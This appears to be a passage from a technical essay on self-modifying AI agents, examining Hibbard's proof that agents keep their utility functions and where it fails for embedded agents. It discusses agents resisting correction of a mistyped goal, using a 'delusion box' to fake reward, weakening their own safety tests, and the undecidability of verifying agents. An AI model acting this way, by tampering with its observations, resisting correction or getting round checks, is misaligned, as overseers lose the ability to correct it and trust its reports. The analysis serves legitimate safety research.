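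### What the proposition leaves out

Taken literally, Proposition 8.1 would also stop the agent from improving its environment model, since a different model would lead to a different policy. Suppose the warehouse machine believes that supplier A makes 90 per cent of its deliveries on time and supplier B 80 per cent. A successor with a better model would have the true figure for A, 60 per cent, and would buy from B. At γ = 0.9, the machine values staying with A at 9 and the successor at 8, so it refuses to adopt the successor, although staying with A is really worth only 6.

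Hibbard answers that an agent has to look back at its record to judge whether a new model is better, because it cannot judge this by looking forward with the model it already has. If A has delivered late 40 times in 100, the procedure that fits a model to the record will lower the estimate. Hibbard counts this procedure as part of the agent's definition, not as an action the agent chooses, so the proposition does not forbid learning, though it also does not guarantee that the agent will learn well. He considers the important conclusion to be that the agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discount.

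The proposition also doesn't show whether the utility function was right to begin with. If the designers of the paperclip machine wanted staples and typed the wrong word, the machine would refuse a correction because it values the corrected version at 0 and the present one at 10. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as the main risk of realistic agents. They also note that a designer may want an agent to try random actions now and then, to avoid getting stuck with a wrong model of the world. Such experiments usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop making them.

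An agent can also defeat its purpose without changing its utility function, by tampering with what the function measures. A realistic chess player will not set its utility to 1, but the theorem does not rule out that it alters the chess program to report a win. Ring and Orseau studied this kind of tampering using a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They argued that a reward-seeking agent will use the box to give itself the maximum reward, and that a Gödel machine's proofs would not prevent this.

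In a further model, they also let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simple case, the agent either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. With the box, the optimal agent receives the maximum reward exactly as long as its code survives, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. It would keep its code, but the task its designers gave it would no longer matter.

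The proposition can still protect a complicated design intention if the designer can write it as a single utility function. Hibbard does this for his intention about human values. The most recent judges score the current history, and the score is zero if any action in the record fails the filter against changing people to please them. This is stricter than the filter in his self-modelling agent, which gives zero only to the offending action. Because the utility function now includes the replacement of judges, the agent has no separate update to delete, and by the proposition it will never choose to change the function. Hibbard's other two intentions do not fit the proposition, because they concern an agent that needs more resources and sometimes acts at random.

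Hibbard names four assumptions on which the proof depends, and his self-modelling agent violates all of them:

1. The agent maximises expected utility. The contradiction at the end of the proof arises only because π* has made the best possible choice after h′.
2. The agent values actions by applying its policy recursively, as in the first equation. The proof uses this to get from the value of a policy after h′ to the value of the pair it chooses there.
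3. The agent and the environment interact only through observations and actions. Otherwise the policy that acts after h′ might not be the one that the agent chose after h.
4. The agent does not choose actions at random. The proof compares one definite pair, ⟨a″, π″⟩, with another, ⟨b, σ⟩.

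## Where that proof breaks for an agent inside its world

### Choosing among estimates

Hibbard's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility exactly, but an agent inside its world has to compare estimates. Suppose the warehouse machine knows that its present policy is worth exactly 10. It estimates the values of 20 alternatives, each truly worth 9.9, with independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 0.1. An alternative looks better than the present policy if its error exceeds 0.1, which happens with probability 0.159. The chance that none of the 20 looks better is 0.841²⁰, or about 0.03. The machine therefore has about a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one apparent improvement, although every alternative is worse.

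The tie-breaking rule does not apply here, because the winning estimate is strictly higher. If π* chooses by estimates, its choice after h′ may not be the best one, so a successor can do better without contradiction.

Halving the standard deviation lowers the chance of a false improvement from 97 to 37 per cent. The machine could instead require a successor to look better by at least 0.2. With that margin, the chance is about 3 per cent for 20 alternatives but 74 per cent for 1,000, so an agent that examines more alternatives needs a wider margin.

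Hibbard's remedy, to keep the agent from acting until its estimated errors fall below a set threshold, works only if errors that are small at the start stay small. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined whether they do. They took the model that Everitt and colleagues had used for perfect maximisers and considered an agent whose expected utility at the start is at most ε below the best possible. They proved that by step t the agent's current policy may be worse than its original policy, on average, by up to

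min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

The first term grows exponentially, and the second is the most that any agent can lose. The worst case comes within a factor of γ of this bound. This is because a loss at step t counts only γ^(t−1) times as much as the same loss at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a small loss now also tolerates a much larger loss later.

At γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 10. Suppose the warehouse machine tolerates a shortfall of 0.1, or 1 per cent. A chain of successors that works perfectly for 44 days and does nothing from day 45 on loses 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so the machine may start on that chain. At γ = 0.99, with the same 1 per cent tolerance, the collapse cannot come before day 460. The loss is tiny if the designers care as little about later days as the discount implies, but if they introduced the discount only to make the calculation manageable, they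 have lost nearly everything they wanted.

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that maximise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, environment model or discount. Such an agent judges every successor by the same nearly correct information and refuses changes that look harmful on that basis. It therefore loses no more than a similar agent that cannot modify itself. The table shows the results of their formulas for an error of 0.01 at γ = 0.9.

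| What is slightly wrong | Limit on the loss at step 1 | At step 45 | At step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices (0.01 below the best at the start) | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
| The utility function (off by up to 0.01) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The environment model (probabilities off by up to 0.01) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

These results assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, the discount is constant, and the agent can make any modification at any time. They also assume that neither the utility function nor the probabilities of observations depend on the modifications, that nobody outside corrects the agent, and that the agent is still Cartesian. The bounds describe the worst case, so they do not imply that a typical agent will collapse.

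The bound on the agent's choices is also an average over observations. Suppose a fire alarm sounds on the first day with probability 0.001, and a successor would do nothing forever after it. That successor loses 9 if the alarm sounds, but its expected loss is only 0.009.

Hibbard's threshold therefore looks more promising for errors in the environment model and utility function than for errors in choosing. Even for those errors, they have to be small after every possible history, and a test before the agent starts to act can cover only a few histories. For errors in choosing, one check at the start is not enough. A machine with a fixed policy could also work for 44 days and then stop, so the comparison between fixed and self-modifying agents holds only if the fixed agent stays within ε of the best after every history. Designers would have to establish the same thing about a self-modifying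 agent after each change. Knowing that it is fallible may not help the agent much because, as Tětek and colleagues point out, its reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

### Changes that make learning less reliable

A change can also raise an agent's utility today while making it worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the "utility-learning tension". Their agent learns a rule from examples, as the warehouse machine might learn to predict which orders will arrive late. It changes itself whenever it can prove that the change raises its utility immediately. (A Gödel machine would count the whole future.)

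In one of their examples, the agent sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that increases its utility. A polynomial of degree d can sort any d + 1 points in any way. With 20 past orders, a polynomial of degree 19 would therefore fit the record perfectly even if the orders had been marked "late" or "on time" by coin toss, so the perfect fit would be no evidence that it would classify the next order correctly.

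Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the family of all the rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. The guarantee is that some number of examples, wherever they come from, is enough to make the agent's rule probably almost as good as the best in the family. Limiting the VC dimension of each version of the agent separately is not enough. A version that contains a single rule has a VC dimension of 0, but if the agent may swap that rule for any other, the family it can reach has an infinite VC dimension.

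Wang and colleagues also proved that the guarantee fails for certain agents that gain utility from capacity itself and can always add more without fitting their data worse. Other agents with no cap on their capacity may or may not lose the guarantee.

Their safeguard, "Two-Gate", allows a change only if the new version stays within a family of limited capacity that the designers fixed in advance, and lowers the error rate on separate test examples by at least 2e + τ. The margin e is set so that the measured error rate of every rule in the family is probably within e of its true rate. Even if the old version's measured rate is too high by e and the new version's too low by e, the true improvement is at least τ. This avoids the problem of the 20 alternatives, because e covers every rule in the family, however many the agent tries. Requiring an improvement of at least τ each time also limits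 the number of changes. If the error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10 per cent, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can change at most ten times.

The guarantee requires examples drawn independently from a fixed source. The warehouse machine's orders don't meet this condition, because they depend on what it bought last month and what it promised its customers. The guarantee also requires the agent to leave the tests alone. If the tests forbid a change that would raise its utility, the agent has a motive to weaken them. A second set of tests to guard the first would need guarding as well, and Wang and colleagues say they have not solved this regress.

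*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the tension to safety. An agent that has damaged its ability to learn may no longer respond to correction, because human feedback works only on an agent that can still learn from it. For Hibbard's agent, that damage would itself violate the design intention, because its designers mean its utility function to become more accurate as it learns.

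### Learning from past changes

The proof also assumes that the agent values an action by working out what its later policies would do. A chess program that searches six moves ahead cannot know what it would play after a twelve-move search without running that search. Similarly, when the warehouse machine considers renting more processors, it can simulate what it would do with them only slowly on the ones it has, and its customers will not wait. The equations also have no terms for new sensors, new kinds of action, or damage to the machine.

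Hibbard's self-modelling agent learns from its past instead. It chooses each action in six steps:

1. It gives every past action i a value, ov(i). This is the total that people just before the action would have given to what followed, or zero if the action fails the filter against changing people to please them.
2. It writes a second history that contains only actions and their values: h′_t = (a₁, ov(1), …, a_t, ov(t)).
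3. It looks for the model that best explains this second history, taking into account both the fit and the model's prior probability: λ(h′_t) = the model q with the highest P(h′_t | q) · ρ(q).
4. From this model it gets the probability that a possible next action a will turn out to have the value r: ρ(r | h′_t a) = ρ(h′_t a r) / Σ ρ(h′_t a r′), summed over all values r′.
5. It averages the values: v(h_t a) = Σ ρ(r | h′_t a) · r, summed over all values r.
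6. It takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose γ = 0.5, so that values range from 0 to 2. Based on earlier rentals, the machine's model predicts that renting processors will be worth 1.8 with probability 0.7 and 0.8 with probability 0.3, an average of 1.5. If continuing without them is worth 1.4, the machine rents them. It can decide this without simulating what it will do with them.

A fuller version of the agent also includes its observations in the second history. The agent does not know its next observation when it chooses, so it averages over the observations its environment model predicts. The last step is the same.

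Hibbard supports the idea with a study in which Ferreira found an approximate relation between a chess program's rating and how far ahead it searches. A programmer can use this relation to predict a program's strength before building it. The self-modelling agent is supposed to learn similar relations between its resources and its success.

However, the record takes time to reflect the value of some changes. Suppose the earlier upgrade shuts the warehouse for a day and the new planner then works, raising the share of punctual orders from 80 to 95 per cent. At γ = 0.9 the old planner is worth 8. The formula scales up a short record as though it would continue in the same way, so the upgrade has a recorded value of 0 after one day and does not overtake the old planner until the tenth. For the same reason, a change that helps at first and does harm later is overvalued for a while.

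Hibbard considers it an advantage that the agent looks no further than its next action, because he does not have to assume anything about what the agent will become. But this also means the proof no longer applies, because it compares what a policy and its successor would do, and the new equations contain no successor. A similar result would require proving that the learned values are accurate.

Hibbard thinks the most anyone could show is that they are "probably approximately accurate". In a finite universe, the agent and its environment have a true model, and under some conditions the learned model approaches it as the record grows. But the true model has far more states than there are Planck times (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds each) in a trillion years, so the learned model would approach it much too slowly to matter in practice.

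A similar agent called Self-AIXI also plans only one step ahead and is uncertain about its own policy. According to Wyeth and Hutter, its designers assume that an optimal policy is among those the agent considers. Reflective oracles make this assumption easy to satisfy, but only for agents with unlimited computing power.

Hibbard defends his agent by pointing to the success of programs that learn the values of actions from experience, such as the DeepMind system that learned seven Atari games and beat earlier programs at six of them. This is good evidence that a program can learn such values when it can play the same game repeatedly. But the rules of an Atari game do not change and no move can alter the player's program, whereas a machine that changes itself may meet a certain kind of change only once.

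The agent's record also leaves out the worst cases, since an agent cannot record the results of an action that destroys it or its ability to keep records. Hibbard wants designers to force upgrades, random choices and damage on the agent during a training period, so that it can learn their effects before it chooses for itself. That would help with the kinds of change the designers think of.

### False memories

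The proof also assumes that the environment can affect the agent only through observations. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring studied what happens if the environment can also rewrite the agent's memory. Their agents have unlimited computing power, but they know the past only through their memory, which the environment may have altered.

The environment can avoid the contradictions that would reveal a false history. Suppose it lets the warehouse machine keep an accurate log for ten days, then erases the last five days and changes the last remaining observation. The machine would have issued every instruction still in the log, so the log looks genuine, and the environment can repeat this forever.

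A reliable clock would expose the trick, because the log would be too short. Orseau and Ring argue that the environment could still fool some agents any number of times with false logs of the right length, as long as it can predict what they would have done. They think this is possible with agents that seek rewards or accurate predictions, because their behaviour can become predictable. They argue that an environment could deceive a knowledge-seeking agent only a limited number of times, because it cannot consistently predict what that agent will do. They do not fully prove these claims about agents with a clock.

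The paper does prove its result about the environment in which every deterministic agent gets no reward. This environment gives the agent the same memory at every step. A deterministic agent chooses its action from that memory alone, so it always takes the same action. From step 3 onwards, the environment gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent took at step 2 and 1 for any other.

However, under this payment rule an agent that chooses at random among k actions averages 1 − 1/k, because all but one of the actions pay. Orseau and Ring give the average as 1/k, and Hibbard repeats their figure. The two figures agree only when there are two actions. With ten actions, the average is 0.9, not 0.1. For the average to be 1/k in general, the environment would have to pay for just one action, chosen from those that the deterministic agent does not take.

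If the environment can supply a false history, π* makes the best choice for that history, which may be a very bad choice for the real one.

### When the environment computes the agent

The environment may also alter the agent's program. Orseau and Ring built their space-time embedded framework in two stages. In the first, the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy that will actually run. The two may differ, so an agent can decide to keep its policy and still lose it. In the second stage, the environment also carries out the agent's computations. What remains is a sequence of agents, π₁, π₂, and so on, whose value is

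v(π_{1:t}) = Σ ρ(π_{t+1} | π_{1:t}) · [γ_{t+1} · u(π_{1:t+1}) + v(π_{1:t+1})], summed over all possible agents π_{t+1}.

Here π_{1:t} is the sequence up to step t, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces a particular agent next. This equation contains no maximum, unlike those for the Cartesian agent, because everything the agent does is already part of what the environment computes. The only choice is made by the programmers, who pick π₁ from the programs short enough for them to write. The statement that an agent never chooses to change its policy has no direct counterpart in this framework. At most, one could hope to prove that a certain first program will probably have good successors.

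Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a patch of cells containing a "heart", a pattern that has to survive. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart is likely to survive longest. That program might have to learn to dodge gliders, but it need not contain the utility function that makes survival its purpose.

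Suppose the warehouse machine's old planner ships 80 per cent of orders on time, but each day there is a 1 per cent chance that something in the building corrupts it. Once corrupted, it ships 50 per cent on time forever. At γ = 0.9, the planner is worth 7.75 instead of 8. If the daily chance is 10 per cent, it is worth 6.58. The calculation is easy once somebody has supplied the daily chance of corruption.

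Hibbard objects that the framework cannot supply these numbers. His own agent learns its environment model from observations, but this framework does not separate observations from the agent and provides no other data in their place. Orseau and Ring concede that they "greatly lack insight into ρ", which stands for the universe we live in. They also point out that if the environment contains the agent's code, for any given agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. A useful proof about an embedded agent therefore has to assume something about its environment.

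Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that an agent in the real world can avoid being altered from outside, and he thinks the only realistic answer is to spend heavily on defending it. Good defences would make a violation of his proof's assumption less likely, but they would not make the assumption true. Estimating how much they help requires the same probabilities that Orseau and Ring's framework leaves unspecified.

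Wyeth and Hutter examined a smaller departure from AIXI. Their "joint AIXI" keeps actions and observations separate but predicts both with one universal prior, so it treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose the warehouse machine gives equal probability to two theories. Under the first, it will order from supplier A with probability 0.9 and deliveries will be late. Under the second, it will order from A with probability 0.1 and deliveries will be punctual. When the machine orders from A, the probability of the first theory rises to 0.9, so the machine expects delays even if its order does nothing to cause them.

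Wyeth and Hutter proved that this can prevent the agent from learning even a trivial environment. In their example, each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will match its action. Ordinary AIXI, which does not try to predict its own actions, would learn this pattern.

The result is limited because no computer program could produce the sequences that cause the failure, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. The failure also depends on using a prior whose probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to environments with an element of chance is an open problem.

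As Meulemans and colleagues note, Wyeth and Hutter meant joint AIXI to illustrate how this approach fails, not to offer a solution. The example also bears on Hibbard's proof, because if an agent's history includes its choice of successor, that choice is also evidence about the world and can change the weights in the proof, just as a customer who reads the machine's code does.

### Choosing at random

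Hibbard's proof leaves out agents that act at random, although randomness can be a good defence. Suppose the warehouse machine plays matching pennies and wins if the coins match. It shows heads with probability p, and its opponent knows p. The opponent will show whichever side the machine is less likely to show, so the machine wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. It never wins if it always shows heads, and its best choice is p = 0.5, which wins half the games. In Hibbard's simulations too, more frequent random choices could stop one player from taking all the resources.

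Randomising gives no advantage against an opponent that does not adapt. If the other coin shows heads 70 per cent of the time whatever the machine does, the machine wins 70 per cent of the games by always playing heads and only 50 per cent by choosing at random. When the result depends only on the history and the action, the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the actions, so it cannot be higher than the best of them. Hibbard's Cartesian agent therefore never needs to randomise. An embedded agent may need to if an opponent has read its program, or if the agent lacks the computing power to model an opponent that is modelling it.

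The self-modelling agent therefore has an extra action, choosing at random. The environment receives only the resulting action. The second history records that the agent chose at random, but not which action resulted, so the agent can learn how well randomising works. If an opponent has learned to predict the agent, its ordinary actions will have done badly in the record, and choosing at random may look best. The agent also needs a private source of random numbers, since an opponent that could read them would predict its choices again.

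The random choice does not give every action the same chance. For each possible action, the agent draws one of the values that the action might have, and the chance of drawing a value is proportional to its probability times its size. The agent then takes the action with the highest draw. (If an opponent predicts it so well that an action's expected value is 0, these chances are undefined, because the formula divides by that expected value.)

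Suppose the warehouse machine can keep its planning on its own computers, which is worth 0.8 for certain, or move it to rented ones, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.5. Moving is worth 0.75 on average, so a machine that does not randomise stays on its own computers. With the random choice, the machine draws the value 1 for the rented computers with probability 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds, and moves whenever it does. So it will probably make a change to itself that it would otherwise have refused.

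Hibbard responds to the problem of randomness by arguing that the agent chooses at random only when doing so has the highest expected value. This limits how often the agent chooses at random, but it has to learn that expected value from its record, which may not yet include a rare random choice that did serious damage. Designers could exclude changes to the agent's own hardware from the random choice, but an opponent might then be able to predict when the agent will make them.

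## Why no general test can certify every agent

Designers who cannot extend Hibbard's proof to embedded agents cannot rely on a general test instead. No program can take the code of every agent and correctly report whether that agent will ever violate its design intention, because such a program would also solve the halting problem. This is true even if the agents have perfect hardware and memory.

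### An agent that waits for a program to finish

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. It is undecidable, which means that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. Suppose a program D did. Someone could then write a program C that reads the text of any program, uses D to predict whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite of what D predicts. When C is given its own text, it halts exactly when D predicts that it runs forever, so D is wrong about C.

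Suppose the warehouse machine runs some unrelated program P in the background, one step a day. The machine ships orders as its designers intended while P is running, and locks the doors if P ever stops. It violates its design intention if and only if P halts, so a test that worked for every agent would solve the halting problem. P might be a search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture in number theory, and then nobody could certify the machine without proving the conjecture. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this construction to prove that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent might ever resist correction or shutdown.

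Simulation can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out. If P halts, a long enough simulation will show the doors locking. If P runs forever, no amount of waiting can confirm that it does, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out. A device that answered halting questions would not solve the overseer's problem if the agents could use it too, because the same argument applies to programs equipped with the device.

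An agent can run into the same difficulty when it makes its own decisions. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) constructed a variant of the trolley problem in which one of a robot's two choices is clearly better, but no algorithm can determine which. They admit that the situation is artificial.

### Rice's theorem

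Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever order more stock than the warehouse can hold. Checking whether a program contains fewer than 1,000 lines is easy, because that depends only on its text.

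The proof resembles the warehouse example. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead). Choose a program b that has the property. For any program P, write a new program that first runs P and then runs b. If P halts, the new program behaves exactly like b and has the property. If P runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore reveal whether P halts.

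### Jilk's theorem

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applied Rice's theorem to agents. He writes a history as a pair (x, y), where x is the string of observations and y the string of actions. The designers' rules take the form of a set G of good histories, which has to meet two conditions:

- G is non-trivial: it contains some histories but not all of them.
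- G is viable: the empty history is good, and for every good history (x, y) and every possible next observation x′, there is an action y′ such that (xx′, yy′) is also good.

A policy has the property V if, after every good history, it picks an action that keeps the history good whatever the agent observes next. This is a strict standard, since it includes good histories that the agent's own actions would never produce. Jilk's theorem is that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent's policy has V. He argues as follows:

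1. The agent is a computer, so its policy is a computable function, though it may be undefined for some histories.
2. Because G is viable, there is a policy that always picks a good action. This policy has V.
3. Because G is non-trivial, there is a bad history. Remove its last action and observation, and repeat until what remains is good. A policy that responds to this good history with the action that made it bad lacks V.
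4. Some policies therefore have V and others lack it.
5. By Rice's theorem, V is undecidable.

The second step does not follow, because the agent has to act before it sees the next observation. Suppose a history of matching pennies is good only if the warehouse machine has matched its opponent's coin in every round. For each coin the opponent might show, there is a matching coin, so G is viable. But the machine has to choose its coin first, so no policy can guarantee a match, and therefore no policy has V. A procedure that always answers "no" is then right about every agent, so the theorem as Jilk states it is false for this G.

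Elsewhere in the paper he defines a condition that repairs this step. G is "consequence-independent" if the last observation never affects whether a history is good. Then an action that is good with one observation is good with all of them.

The policy in the second step must also be one that a program can compute. Suppose the only good action on day n is to ship if the nth program on some list of all programs halts, and to wait if it does not. There is a good action every day, but no program can always find it, so "no" is again the right answer for every agent. Assuming that a program can decide whether a history is good is enough to rule this case out, because a policy can then check one action after another until it finds a good one.

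The last step also needs clarifying, because Jilk defines V for maps from histories to actions, while Rice's theorem is about programs. No test could take a map with infinitely many entries as input, so the question has to be whether the policy that a given program computes has V. Programs that compute the same policy get the same answer, so Rice's theorem applies.

With these repairs the theorem holds. But Rice's theorem also covers programs that hang, and a designer might promise that every agent will always act on time. Given that promise, if the rules restrict only the first day's action, a test can run each agent for one day. If agents can break the rules on arbitrarily late days, the question remains undecidable, because the machine that runs P one step a day always acts on time and so satisfies the promise.

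### Rules about successors

Jilk also considers what he calls a "deontological governor", which sits between the agent and its motors, compares each proposed action with G, and replaces any action that would make the history bad. Designers could verify the governor once and leave it in place while the agent learns or its programmers revise its code. They would have to revise G only when they changed the sensors or motors.

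The governor works only if G is decidable, and rules about successors may not be. If the warehouse machine may install any program it likes, G should allow it to install only programs that will keep to G themselves. To judge a successor that waits for P to finish, the governor would have to know whether P halts. (Jilk's own argument is that nobody can decide whether a successor correctly classifies every history as good or bad. But a successor only needs to act well, so the example with P is more to the point.)

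He suggests requiring every successor to carry the same governor. This would tie successors to the same kinds of observations and actions, and Jilk is unsure whether a governor could always tell that a series of actions amounts to installing another one. Designers could instead allow a successor only if it comes with a proof that a program can check. That rule is decidable, but it excludes some successors that would have behaved well. (An agent that relies on such proofs faces a further obstacle, Löb's theorem.)

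Eubanks (2008) raises a similar problem in *Survival Strategies* for a self-modifying system that tries to survive forever. The system starts with a "Rule Zero" against destroying itself. To be sure that it will never drop this rule, it would have to simulate every change it might make, every further change those might lead to, and so on. Eubanks concludes that no general procedure can determine whether a self-modifying robot will ever drop the rule. He then reduces every such system's chance of survival by Ω, the probability that a program written by coin tosses halts. This does not follow, because engineers do not choose programs at random.

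### A proof for one agent

These results still allow proofs about particular agents. Jilk gives the example of an agent that never outputs an action, which is easy to verify. Eubanks quotes Byron Cook, who led a Microsoft project on proving that programs terminate. Cook wanted a tool that would succeed on 99.9 per cent of the programs people write, and he pointed out that Turing's result does not rule out such a tool.

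For a single agent, a correct "test" always exists, because either the program that prints "safe" or the one that prints "unsafe" is right. A proof is a way to find out which.

Whatever true axioms designers choose, some well-behaved agents cannot be proved well-behaved from them. Suppose every well-behaved agent did have such a proof. A procedure could then simulate any agent while listing all the proofs that follow from the axioms, and it would eventually find either a violation or a proof that there will never be one. This would decide every case, which is impossible. Designers can still choose not to build agents that they cannot certify.

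A test can certify some agents without judging every agent correctly. If it approves an agent only when it finds a proof that the agent keeps its design intention, it will never approve a bad agent, though it will reject some good ones. To be useful in practice, it must approve at least one agent that people would want to use.

### Agents that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend that designers build agents only from a finite set of models and operations that provably have the desired property, combined in ways that preserve it. This gives an infinite family of agents, each with a proof that it has the property. They see their argument as support for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to build AI from components with proven safety properties.

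Melo and colleagues assume that the model always halts and that designers already have a computable judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" or "false". The judge must approve at least one output for every input. A test can try every 20-bit input in about a million runs, but there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs of 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, much like Jilk's governor, that judges each output as it appears and replaces a rejected one with a stock output that the judge accepts.

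They also claim that a system's other properties become decidable once it is certain to halt. This is true if its inputs have a fixed length, but not in general. For example, a program could read a number n and misbehave if another program P halts within n steps. This program always halts, but some n makes it misbehave if and only if P halts, which no general test can decide.

Melo and colleagues recognise a related problem with language models that run in a loop. Each call to the model ends, but an agent that keeps calling it may never stop. They suggest a counter that ends the whole run, or a small set of final states, perhaps 32, that the system can never leave, so that specialists can examine each one. They also propose a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until it exceeds any possible reward. This penalty only gives the agent a motive to stop, whereas a counter that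 the agent cannot alter forces it to stop.

A warehouse has to operate for years. If its machine shuts down each night and reloads its saved memory each morning, the short runs form a sequence with no limit, so the original question arises again. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and that an agent that always halts may still be misaligned.

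### A limited number of steps

Nayebi doubts that people will restrict the kinds of agents they build, and proposes a design that makes an agent accept correction. In a one-round game, the agent can act at once, ask a human for approval, or switch itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch within reach, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, its deference score drops from 1 to −1, which lowers its utility by 14. It could gain at most 8 from truthfulness, 3 from avoiding irreversible effects and 2 from the task, a total of 13, so it asks for approval.

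That proof assumes that the agent maximises this sum exactly. For several rounds and approximate, learned utilities, Nayebi gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound grows exponentially with time, as does the loss that Tětek and colleagues found in self-modifying agents. The bound holds only if each safety margin exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the discount γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi gives a looser limit, 1/3 at best, and suggests clipping the rewards at higher discounts, such as the warehouse machine's 0.9.

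Every successor in this design inherits the same five utilities, but an attacker might overwrite them. Since no test can judge every agent this could produce, Nayebi asks only whether an agent misbehaves within a fixed number of steps, H. If neither the agent nor its environment involves chance, one simulation of H steps gives the answer.

When an agent's behaviour involves chance, the proposed test runs many simulations, adds noise to protect privacy, and approves the agent if the estimated frequency of misbehaviour is below 1/4. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of misbehaving would usually pass. Nayebi counts an agent as safe only if this chance is exactly zero, which sampling cannot establish. For example, an agent might guess the answer to a logic puzzle with 100 yes-or-no variables and misbehave only if the guess is correct. If the puzzle has exactly one solution, the chance of misbehaviour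 is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. To distinguish this from zero, a test would have to determine whether the puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all such puzzles. The part of Nayebi's proposal that can be run efficiently therefore estimates how often an agent misbehaves, and it can miss rare violations.

The limit on steps matters too, because the machine that waits for P will pass a test of H steps if P halts at step H + 1. Nayebi is thinking of tests covering thousands of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, but a warehouse machine should keep its design intention for years. According to *A Turing test for free will* (2013), deciding what a program will answer within T steps generally takes more than T steps. A general test that covers ten years would therefore need at least as much computation as the agent performs in that time.

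### A finite universe

Hibbard replies that undecidability depends on infinite sets, which are not needed to describe a finite universe. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. This limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so Hibbard takes 10¹²⁴ bits as a safe bound for the next trillion years. If there are finitely many states, a claim about all of them is a finite list of claims, one per state. "The machine never locks the doors" becomes "it does not lock them in state 1, and it does not lock them in state 2", and so on. A procedure can check each item, so every such question is decidable.

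The halting problem becomes decidable in the same way. A machine with n bits of memory and no input has 2ⁿ possible states. If it has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. The procedure needs at most 1,024 steps for 10 bits, but it may need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 bits, which is far more than the number of Planck times in a trillion years (fewer than 10⁶³).

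Hibbard's argument is correct, but it does not provide a usable test. For any finite set of questions, a table of the right answers exists and a program could look them up, but knowing that the table exists does not help anyone fill it in. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) describes how Calude, Dinneen and Shu settled the halting problem for programs of up to 84 bits on one particular machine, by running programs and proving that others never stop. Their method does not scale to programs of arbitrary length.

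Melo and colleagues add that such a test needs a much larger computer than the one it examines, and that checking the larger computer would require an even larger one. Hibbard accepts that an agent may lack the resources to check every case. It would then have to look for shorter proofs, and might not find them.

### What a proof costs

Jilk accepts that people can prove properties of particular agents, but he thinks the work would be prohibitive. They would need a new proof whenever they changed the code, and the proof for a learning agent would have to cover every history it might learn from. Engineers do verify microprocessors, but they usually have a stable specification (a formal statement of the property they want to prove) before they design the logic. Jilk expects the developers of general AI to keep changing theirs. He says a breakthrough in software theorem proving might reduce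 the work.

His estimate of the labour is now out of date. In 2026, AI systems produced large mathematical proofs that a computer could check step by step. People don't need to trust the system that wrote such a proof, because they can rely on a much simpler program that checks it. If engineers revised the agent every week and each proof took them 1,000 hours, they would need 52,000 hours a year, but they could keep up if an AI system could write each proof overnight.

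Jilk also exaggerates how much work each revision requires. If a revision leaves a component and its assumptions unchanged, earlier proofs about that component still hold. His own governor depends on this, since it needs no new proof when programmers revise the agent it governs.

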